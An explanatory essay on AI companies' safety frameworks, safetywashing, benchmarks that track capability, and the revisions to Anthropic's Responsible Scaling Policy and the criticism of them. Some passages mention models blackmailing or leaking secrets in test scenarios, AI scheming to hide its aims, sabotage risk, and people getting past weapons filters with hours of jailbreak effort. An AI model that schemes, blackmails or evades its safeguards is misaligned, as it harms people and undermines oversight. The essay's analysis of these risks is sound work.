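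Some companies loosened the wording of their safety frameworks from one version to the next. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to have outside red teams test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing of its safeguards and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

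Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that would oversee its decisions. The third framework referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". The second framework also set a threshold for AI that could substantially speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. The third dropped the figure and the dates. It also changed a commitment that the company "will" update a safety case to a statement that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary.

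There can be good reasons for such changes. A threshold may measure the wrong thing, and a company that doesn't yet know which safeguard will work may be wise not to name one. A company's internal practice may also stay the same while its public document becomes vaguer. But neither company explained the changes that SaferAI criticised, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were correcting mistakes or retreating from their commitments. Companies can explain such changes, as Anthropic did at length when it replaced its own framework in February 2026.

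Several frameworks also make safeguards depend on what competitors do, so a commitment can weaken without any change to its text. If one company lowers its safeguards, another company that measures its risk against the rest of the industry can lower its safeguards too.

### What companies do with their commitments

A company may ignore its own framework even if the framework scores well. xAI had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A careful company may also publish a sparse framework. SaferAI defends scoring only the text on the grounds that frameworks are supposed to let outsiders hold companies to account, which outsiders can't do if companies don't describe their practices. That is a good reason to ask for fuller documents, but it doesn't make the scores a measure of safety.

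The ranking of companies can depend on which evidence is counted. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, because Meta described threats and its monitoring more explicitly. AI Lab Watch, which also counted safety research and other conduct, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

The obvious remedy would be to check companies' conduct against their written commitments, but part of that would be difficult even for an auditor with full access to a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as nascent, so an auditor might struggle to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. This difficulty matters more now that some laws refer to companies' safety frameworks.

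The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, provides newer scores. It uses SaferAI's list of indicators for frameworks, but its own panel of experts assigns the grades, and its compilers had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Five of the nine companies it covers had a framework, with grades from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI. The other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had none. Because a different panel assigned these grades, and as letters rather than percentages, they don't show whether scores have risen or fallen since 2025.

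The index also covers conduct outside the frameworks, where companies again seem to adopt some parts of a measure but not others. The leading companies test their models for dangerous abilities and describe their methods. But none of the nine had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its latest flagship model would help someone cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The index lists strong outside testing among OpenAI's merits, but the company disclosed that some of this testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Testing this late can still protect the public, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the company's own use of the model.

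AI companies' whistleblowing policies are similarly uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs, and both let employees report concerns in several ways, including anonymously. But the Future of Life Institute found that even the leading companies scored at or near zero on the standards for investigating reports and checking that the reporting system works.

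## Safetywashing and how to detect it

A company can publish a whistleblowing policy without ever checking that anyone investigates the reports. Critics would call this safetywashing, since outsiders who read the policy may think staff are better protected than they are.

### Where the word came from

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a short LessWrong post of that title in July 2022. It comes from "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. As the field attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to exaggerate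 how much their projects helped.

The word is probably older. One commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018, though Scholl had searched for earlier uses and found little.

*Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post drafted independently of Scholl's, makes much the same argument in more detail. It suggests that a company might choose whichever approach to safety is convenient, or set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. People who care about the danger might then join a harmful company by mistake. The company would also have less reason to do the real work, because it would already have the public's approval.

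### Decoupling

Sociologists have long studied the gap between what organisations adopt and what they do. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures that seem to have little effect on daily work. They argued that organisations adopt these not only to coordinate work, which was the usual explanation, but also because meeting society's expectations brings legitimacy and resources. For example, when safety and pollution became public issues with their own professions and programmes, organisations added those too.

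The expected forms often fit the work badly. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even if hardly anyone rides. An organisation that checked closely how well its formal structure matched its work would mostly produce a public record of its own failures. So it keeps the structure and the work apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It leaves the work to professionals, keeps its goals vague, avoids collecting figures on results and makes its inspections ceremonial. Hospitals, for instance, promise to treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

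Decoupling is easier when outsiders can't judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they can't as easily show that a school has taught a pupil badly. AI safety is more like schooling, because nobody can reliably inspect a model for the worst dangers. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. If that holds for AI companies, similar safety frameworks may be weak evidence that two companies behave similarly.

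Meyer and Rowan's paper presents a theory based on earlier research and doesn't measure how common decoupling is. They thought that people who publicly commit to a policy often work informally to make things turn out well, so they weren't accusing organisations of fraud. Decoupling becomes safetywashing when an organisation offers the policy as evidence of what it does.

### Relabelling ordinary work

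The simplest kind of safetywashing is when a company describes something it would have done anyway as safety work. Scholl mentioned a new company that planned to train AI to use every software interface in the world. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would collect feedback about what people want. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good but knew about it only from the company's website.

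Research can be relabelled as safety research without anyone planning it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), a study of safety tests, describes how people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. The label can also bring companies publicity and help academics win grants.

A critic can ask whether the company would have done the same work if nobody had cared about safety. The answer may be yes even when the work helps. Hotels save on laundry by putting up signs that ask guests to reuse their towels, and Scholl thought the signs probably help the environment a little. Similarly, an AI company might make its models better at following instructions because customers pay for that, which might also prevent some accidents. That benefit would have come without any safety proposal, so it shouldn't count as an effect of one.

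### Measures that improve anyway

A company can also report real progress on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) whose scores rise whenever models become more capable. Ren and colleagues designed a way to find such benchmarks and applied it to 26 chat models.

They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If *w* is the list of weights, *B* × *w* gives one capability score for each model. These scores accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table.

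Ren and colleagues arranged the results of each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capability using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one reverses the other and around zero if they are unrelated. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

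| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
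| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on TruthfulQA and call this progress on honesty. On some other benchmarks, the more capable models scored worse because they flattered users more and knew more about weapons. This is a reason not to assume that more capable models are safer overall.

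Two measures of the same property can differ widely in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues found that one measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so it rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

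Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer with 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. Another model is right 95% of the time but gives every answer with 85% confidence. Its calibration is worse, yet its Brier score is about 0.06. A developer could advertise the second model as better calibrated by choosing the Brier score as the measure.

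A benchmark can be misused even when its designers give clear instructions. BBQ, a test for social bias, uses ambiguous questions to check whether a model relies on stereotypes. Its designers also included plain questions for comparison. Scores on the plain questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting those scores as a safety result.

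The method can be unfair to a good benchmark. If the companies that build the most capable models also do the most safety training, the benchmark's scores will track capability even though the safety training caused the improvement. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues accept. A benchmark that gave out scores at random would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation is most useful as a warning that a better score could have come from general progress. The company should then show that its safety work made the difference, which it could do by comparing the same model with and without the safety technique.

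### Work since 2024

The correlations in the table describe chat models from 2024 or earlier, and later research suggests that they can change a lot. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions. It measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had classed GPQA as a safety benchmark because researchers used it in work on supervising very capable AI. They found that it mostly measured capability.

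R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. When Wang, Han and colleagues gave safe and unsafe records equal weight, models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores. When they counted only how many safe records a model recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues used more than nine, but a correlation found in one group of models still may not hold for another.

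R-Judge's headline measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that labeled every record unsafe would catch all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

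Wang, Han and colleagues also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. In a larger group of 40, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the true correlation may be the same in both groups.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that evaluators might reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, which was too weak to help anyone design a weapon. The method has also spread beyond safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026) names Ren and colleagues' work as the closest precedent for its audit of academic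 claims about what AI can do.

Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability, and that developers reassess old benchmarks as training methods change. The newer results support both recommendations, and suggest also reporting which models and which scoring rule were used to calculate the correlation.

### Procedures that cannot change a decision

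A company may carry out a safety procedure properly even though it has already made the decision the procedure is meant to inform. If no test result would change the release date, even a rigorous test does not make that release safer, though it might help with the next model. Meyer and Rowan's ceremonial inspections are a version of this, as was the Nimrod safety case, which people wrote to confirm their assumption that the aircraft was safe.

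To detect safetywashing, an outsider can ask the company before the procedure starts which result would change the decision, who has the authority to change it, and whether the result will arrive in time. A company that can't name such a result probably doesn't have one in mind. Asking afterwards is less useful, because the company can easily claim that a worse result would have changed the decision.

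A few past decisions are weak evidence of whether a safety check is genuine. If a genuine check would block one model in ten, there would still be a 59% chance that a company's first five models all passed. Twenty approvals in a row would be more suspicious, since the chance of that is 12%. Even then, staff may have fixed the problems before the formal review, so smaller effects, such as a delay or an extra filter, are worth looking for. A decade without a single expulsion for poor performance, as under Responsible Care, is much stronger evidence that a check is not genuine.

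### Why cheap claims say little

Outsiders often can't see inside a company, so they have to judge it by what it says and does in public. An action is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a sincere company is more likely to take it than an insincere one.

Suppose that 30% of companies are sincere about safety. All of the sincere companies publish a safety policy, and so do 90% of the others, because a policy is easy to write and looks good. Out of 1,000 companies, 300 sincere and 630 insincere companies would have a policy. Someone who learns that a company has published one should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that it is sincere from 30% to only 32%.

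Now suppose that 80% of sincere companies take some step that requires a sacrifice, and only 10% of insincere ones do. That makes 240 sincere companies and 70 insincere ones, so a company that takes the step has a 77% chance of being sincere. About 20 easy-to-make claims would provide as much evidence as this one step if they were independent, but they wouldn't be, because a company willing to publish one policy for show will probably publish several.

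Every sincere company in the example publishes an easy policy, so a company without one must be insincere. Real companies are less predictable, but failing to do something easy can still be more informative than doing it.

The best signals of sincerity are steps that would hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one. Expense alone isn't enough, because a rich company can fund a research institute purely for the publicity, and the institute costs a sincere company just as much. Letting outside evaluators publish whatever they find is a better signal, since it carries little risk for a company with nothing to hide but could ruin one that has been misleading people. None of the twelve safety frameworks promised to do this.

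Signals can also become less informative. If customers came to expect the costly step and half of insincere companies took it, taking it would raise belief in a company's sincerity to only 41%. Even a sincere company can be wrong about how to make its models safe.

### Calling an approach false when nobody knows the right one

One reader of *Beware safety-washing* objected that safetywashing is harder to identify than greenwashing, because critics can measure a company's carbon emissions or find out how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader feared that people would use the word to attack anyone who disagreed with them. The post had also counted it as safetywashing to say "safety" and mean unbiased or inoffensive AI, but the reader thought that making today's AI harmless could be good preparation for making future AI harmless.

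The author agreed that nobody needed another bludgeon but doubted that the right approach to climate or farming was so clear either. The author also thought motives differed. One company might work on preventing sexist outputs to learn how to control its models, while another might do so because the harder problems looked too difficult and the public would count the work as safety anyway. The reader replied that some researchers work on nearer dangers because they find the arguments that AI could cause human extinction weak, and that they could fairly call this work AI safety.

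Disagreement about priorities shouldn't count as safetywashing. But critics can often test a specific claim without knowing which approach is right. For example, they can check whether scores on a benchmark rise with capability, or whether a test finished after the decision it was meant to inform. These checks don't require judging motives, which is useful because people can deceive themselves when their employer benefits from a conclusion. Scholl acknowledged that some people who put up the hotel signs sincerely care.

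### Questionnaires about existential risk

Dan Hendrycks, who later worked on the benchmark study with Ren, suggested a remedy in the comments on Scholl's post. He and his colleagues had introduced "X-Risk Sheets", questionnaires for researchers who say their paper reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). The researchers have to explain how the paper helps and give evidence that it doesn't merely make AI more capable.

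The sheets reminded another commenter of the safety forms that psychology students fill in before an experiment. Most students did what they had already planned and, just before the deadline, bent their answers to fit. The commenter also criticised a completed sheet for a paper on forecasting, which argued that better forecasts would help political leaders handle the turbulence AI might cause. The commenter thought almost any AI paper could claim to reduce the risk at that level of abstraction. The commenter had worked on AI forecasting for two years and had stopped because it didn't seem to matter for alignment. If the sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, which would increase safetywashing.

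One of Hendrycks's employees replied that researchers already make such claims in conversation and to funders, where they can adjust the story to the listener. A sheet gives critics a fixed text to attack, as the commenter had arguably just shown by attacking the forecasting example. The employee would have worried if every conference required a sheet, but saw less danger in asking for one only from people who wanted safety funding or already described their work as safety research.

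Neither side had data on what the sheets did, and they mostly disagreed about how critically people would read the answers. If funders reject weak answers, a sheet is a greater burden for an insincere researcher than for a sincere one, but if nobody checks them, it is another claim that is easy to make.

### The widening meaning of "safety"

Relabelling is easier when a word covers more. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare current uses of "safety" with its usual meaning in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. They argue that the word now also covers new kinds of harm, including unjust social structures and human extinction, and milder harm, such as low mood or compulsive use of social media, where engineers had mainly worried about death, injury and trauma.

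This complicates the complaint that companies use "safety" to mean unbiased AI when they should mean preventing catastrophe. To the engineers, long-term existential risk is one of the newer additions to the meaning of "safety", so neither camp can easily accuse the other of misappropriating the word.

Fearnley and Habli think the change encourages people to consider more of the ways AI can cause harm, but they don't say whether it is good overall. It has also led to quarrels within the field, and they quote the philosopher John Tasioulas's complaint that a 2023 summit declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

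One expected benefit of safety cases is that developers will have to specify which harms they mean. Asking companies to be this specific also helps against safetywashing. A company that says it has doubled its safety staff might mean people who study catastrophic misuse or people who moderate offensive language. Both groups may do valuable work, but only the first would matter to someone worried about biological weapons.

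### Holding companies to empty words

Even an insincere promise may be useful. Employees can quote it when they argue with management, and journalists can compare it with what the company does. Meyer and Rowan thought that displays of commitment were more than empty affirmations, because people who took part in them also committed themselves to making things work. Embarrassment has prompted action inside Anthropic, and California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

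An empty promise can give critics a standard to hold a company to, but it can also reassure people who would otherwise have pressed for something better. Which effect is larger probably depends on how precise the promise is. Critics could compare Grok 4 with xAI's draft framework only because the draft contained specific thresholds. A statement that the company took cybersecurity seriously would not have allowed that comparison. But xAI soon dropped those thresholds, so critics may have only a short time to hold a company to what it has said.

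## What AI companies do when a safety commitment becomes costly

xAI dropped its thresholds without explaining why, so outsiders can only guess at its reasons. Anthropic has explained its own retreat at length, and its critics have replied in detail. The history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is therefore probably the best evidence of how a company behaves when a safety promise starts to look expensive.

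### The RSP from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made if-then commitments that called for stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), as models became more capable. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need. The company already suspected that it couldn't put some of the later safeguards in place alone, and it hoped governments would see the danger in time to help.

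The policy had an escape clause from the start. As GovAI explains, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, from October 2024, required much less. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

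Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the writing of version 3.0, says that a clause of this kind was part of the plan all along. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's original suggestion, which was more demanding than version 2. Before using the clause, a developer would have to exhaust other ways of reducing the danger from its rivals and tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

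Other revisions gave the company more discretion. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that version 2 turned the threshold for models that can copy themselves into a "checkpoint", which called for more tests but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company built models at the current one. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as the threshold version 2 added for models that could significantly speed up AI research. That threshold became one of the hardest to judge.

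### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because, according to Karnofsky, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The strongest point in favour of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is that the company took on a real burden when the evidence was doubtful, as a cautious policy should require.

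The main new safeguard was a set of filters that checked users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters required work from many departments that had other priorities. Engineers built them into the production systems and kept them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure partner companies offering the model used the same filters.

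Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have prioritized the protection, and it would have been weak because so many things have to go right. After Anthropic published a report on the safeguards, anyone who wanted to change one was likely to be told that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

He is unsure whether the filters deserved all this effort. He also worries that protecting model weights drew people away from routine security, which is dull but helps against many kinds of attack.

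Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick a public model than to steal one, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. That may be right, but Karnofsky reports that some staff had believed they were meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time they had. Anthropic therefore met a somewhat easier standard than the one it had set.

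Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned how much protection the filters give. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he estimated that anyone could get past any model's safeguards with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious weapons project. But his example involved a chemical weapon that the filters weren't meant to cover. Someone involved in that test replied that getting past the biological filters had taken about 40 hours of work, and that the weakness had since been fixed. Another commenter pointed out that monitors can more easily catch an attacker who needs many attempts. The filters are probably a moderate obstacle, and Anthropic might not have built them without the policy.

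### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the language implying it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever competitors did. For more dangerous future models, it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

The industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ clearly for models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapon. Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that its model won't make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying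 routes to a weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them early.

Two kinds of document replaced the implied promise to pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company calls "ambitious but achievable" and doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, the company assesses the overall danger from its models. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If the company relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

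GovAI points out that the new version also reversed the baseline for future safeguards. Under version 2, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

The two rules would often lead to the same result if everyone knew what safeguards each company had, but they differ when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. Suppose that Anthropic can find out about its rivals' safeguards in 40% of cases, and finds strong safeguards in half of those. Under the old rule, it would keep strong safeguards in the 20% of cases where it knows its rivals have them and the 60% where it can't tell, or 80% in total. Under the new rule, it would adopt them in only the first 20%, leaving aside cases where it has a clear lead.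 Anthropic says that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether its conditions apply.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached AI R&D-4, the point at which a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic thus dropped the threshold as it was becoming less able to show that its models were below it. It didn't avoid all scrutiny, though, because it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

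Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to be burdensome. But the change took a year of work inside the company, where Karnofsky had started pushing for it in February 2025. A public commitment does seem to constrain a company somewhat, even if the company can rewrite it.

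Later versions made smaller changes. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which slightly limits management. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also announced in April that it had started ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention, which met two Roadmap goals that were clearly achievable.

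### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Karnofsky argues that the old policy had begun to make Anthropic's safety work worse. Anthropic had asked what would make the risk low and made the answer a requirement, without asking whether it could meet that requirement. Staff generally understood the next levels to require protection against theft by states. Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it would amount to a pause.

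He thinks a pause would have achieved little. Some companies close behind would have seen it as an opportunity, and it probably wouldn't have convinced governments because of what he calls the "grey zone". A company may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. If it paused during that time, he expects it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

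So if staff had declared a model over the line, they would have badly damaged the company with little benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. But when a case is unclear, several answers are reasonable, and people can choose the convenient one without being dishonest.

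The German banks' behavior supports this part of Karnofsky's argument, because they estimated lower default rates when a high estimate would have required them to hold more capital. Without that requirement, the banks would have made more honest estimates but had less protection when borrowers defaulted, and nobody concluded that it should be dropped. The other way to reduce the pressure on a company's judgment is to have someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky wants outside review too, but he calls it experimental, and version 3.0 requires it only at a very high level of capability.

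He also argues that achievable goals motivate people better. Staff facing the ASL-4 requirements could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far off. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. He thinks the ASL-3 filters succeeded because everyone knew that the company had publicly promised them and that failing would be embarrassing. In his view, the threat of a pause added little. This is plausible, but the filters were developed under that threat, so their success isn't evidence of how well a goal works without it.

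Karnofsky says that a company that had adopted a pause commitment only to look good would drop it as soon as it mattered. He would rather companies publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps, so that outsiders can compare them and press the weaker companies to improve. He accepts that the policy's text does not force a company to write good ones.

Whether a company should ever stop alone depends a good deal on how others would respond. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave some rough numbers. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and 60% of the time if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome if the rival carried on. But a pause might also persuade everyone to slow down. If that raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%, a pause would be worthwhile if it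 had more than a 57% chance of persuading them. Karnofsky thinks the chance is low at present but could rise. He has a private document describing when a unilateral pause would be right, which Habryka asked him to publish.

### The critics

Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, objected to such policies in October 2023, soon after the first version appeared. He argued that the policies left out basic parts of risk management, such as stating how likely a given harm can be before it becomes unacceptable, and that their name made them sound stronger than they were. Anthropic later said that its pre-set capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. A clearer statement of acceptable risk might have exposed this problem earlier, though it differs somewhat from the fault Campos described.

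Many of the complaints in 2026 were about broken trust. In his replies to Karnofsky, Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He said they had also told him that the company was on track to protect itself against state hackers, though he had warned them that it couldn't. He thinks such assurances led people outside the company to make serious strategic mistakes. For example, some wanted to beat China to powerful AI and believed that Anthropic could stop China from stealing its models. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though the RSP always allowed revisions.

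Habryka also thinks if-then commitments wasted much of the AI safety community's effort, and that people should have asked governments for direct limits on AI development. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the RSP, replied that his case for it had always depended on such policies becoming regulation. He now considers that extremely unlikely, so he agrees that people should put less faith in the original plan. This is a significant concession, but it doesn't show that direct limits would have had a better chance.

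The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise, but he still counted it as a broken promise. He argued that Karnofsky had misunderstood how commitments work. In his view, public anger deters companies from breaking their commitments, and if a company treats that anger as a reason to stop making commitments, nothing is left to enforce them. He suggested that Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do something, not "committed" to doing it. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period when doing so significantly harmed its own interests.

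Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the RSP. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader searched for a written prediction from before the change and couldn't find one, but Habryka remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions in front of about 30 people in 2024. "Empty" goes too far, though, because the policy contributed to the filters of 2025.

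Another LessWrong commenter questioned Anthropic's claim that its thresholds had failed to create agreement about the danger. The commenter had expected Anthropic to announce at this point that its commitments were coming into force and that no company could tell whether its models were safe, and then to ask governments and rivals to act. The commenter thought Anthropic had hardly tried this. Karnofsky would reply that such an appeal would have failed, but he has no example of a company trying it.

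The argument was still going in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pledge. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably didn't all object for the same reasons.

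GovAI's researchers had mixed views of version 3.0. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway won't cause the same public reaction as a broken promise. They became more positive as they looked more closely, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

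They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They preferred the last option. They also thought the company could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals or board approval for releasing its most capable models. They worried most that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from promises to pause, although Anthropic's example may not have been the cause.

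### Scoring Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt had predicted much of this in January 2025, when he wrote about "high-assurance" safety cases. He defined these as thorough arguments that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and suggested a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime as a rough standard. If companies built AI within four years that outperforms top human experts, he gave them less than a 20% chance of producing such safety cases. He also thought no company was likely to hold off building such AI just because it lacked a high-assurance case.

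Part of his reasoning was technical and concerned scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. Even if the evidence turned out very favourable, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming only to about 3%. To get the risk from there to 0.25%, a company would have to justify a further reduction of about twelvefold. One way would be to show that the AI couldn't do serious harm even if it were scheming. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction of this kind would be infeasible without an unacceptable burden.

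Greenblatt also argued that companies would have incentives not to pause. A pause long enough to meet the standard would ruin a company's competitive position, and its leaders would believe they were more responsible than their rivals. He agreed that a notably more responsible company shouldn't pause alone in most such circumstances, so he wasn't accusing anyone of bad faith.

| What Greenblatt wrote in January 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
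|---|---|---|
| Companies have under a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases if they build expert-beating AI within four years | Forecasters still treat such AI as a future development, and Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause without a strong safety argument | Open, but leaning his way |
| No company is likely to hold back alone for lack of such a case | Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to do so | Right so far |
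| Companies will spend only a small amount of time on delays for safety | Anthropic delayed one training run by at least six weeks | Right so far |
| Companies show almost no public interest in coordinating a slowdown | More than 1,000 employees and Anthropic's chief executive have called for one | True then, but out of date |

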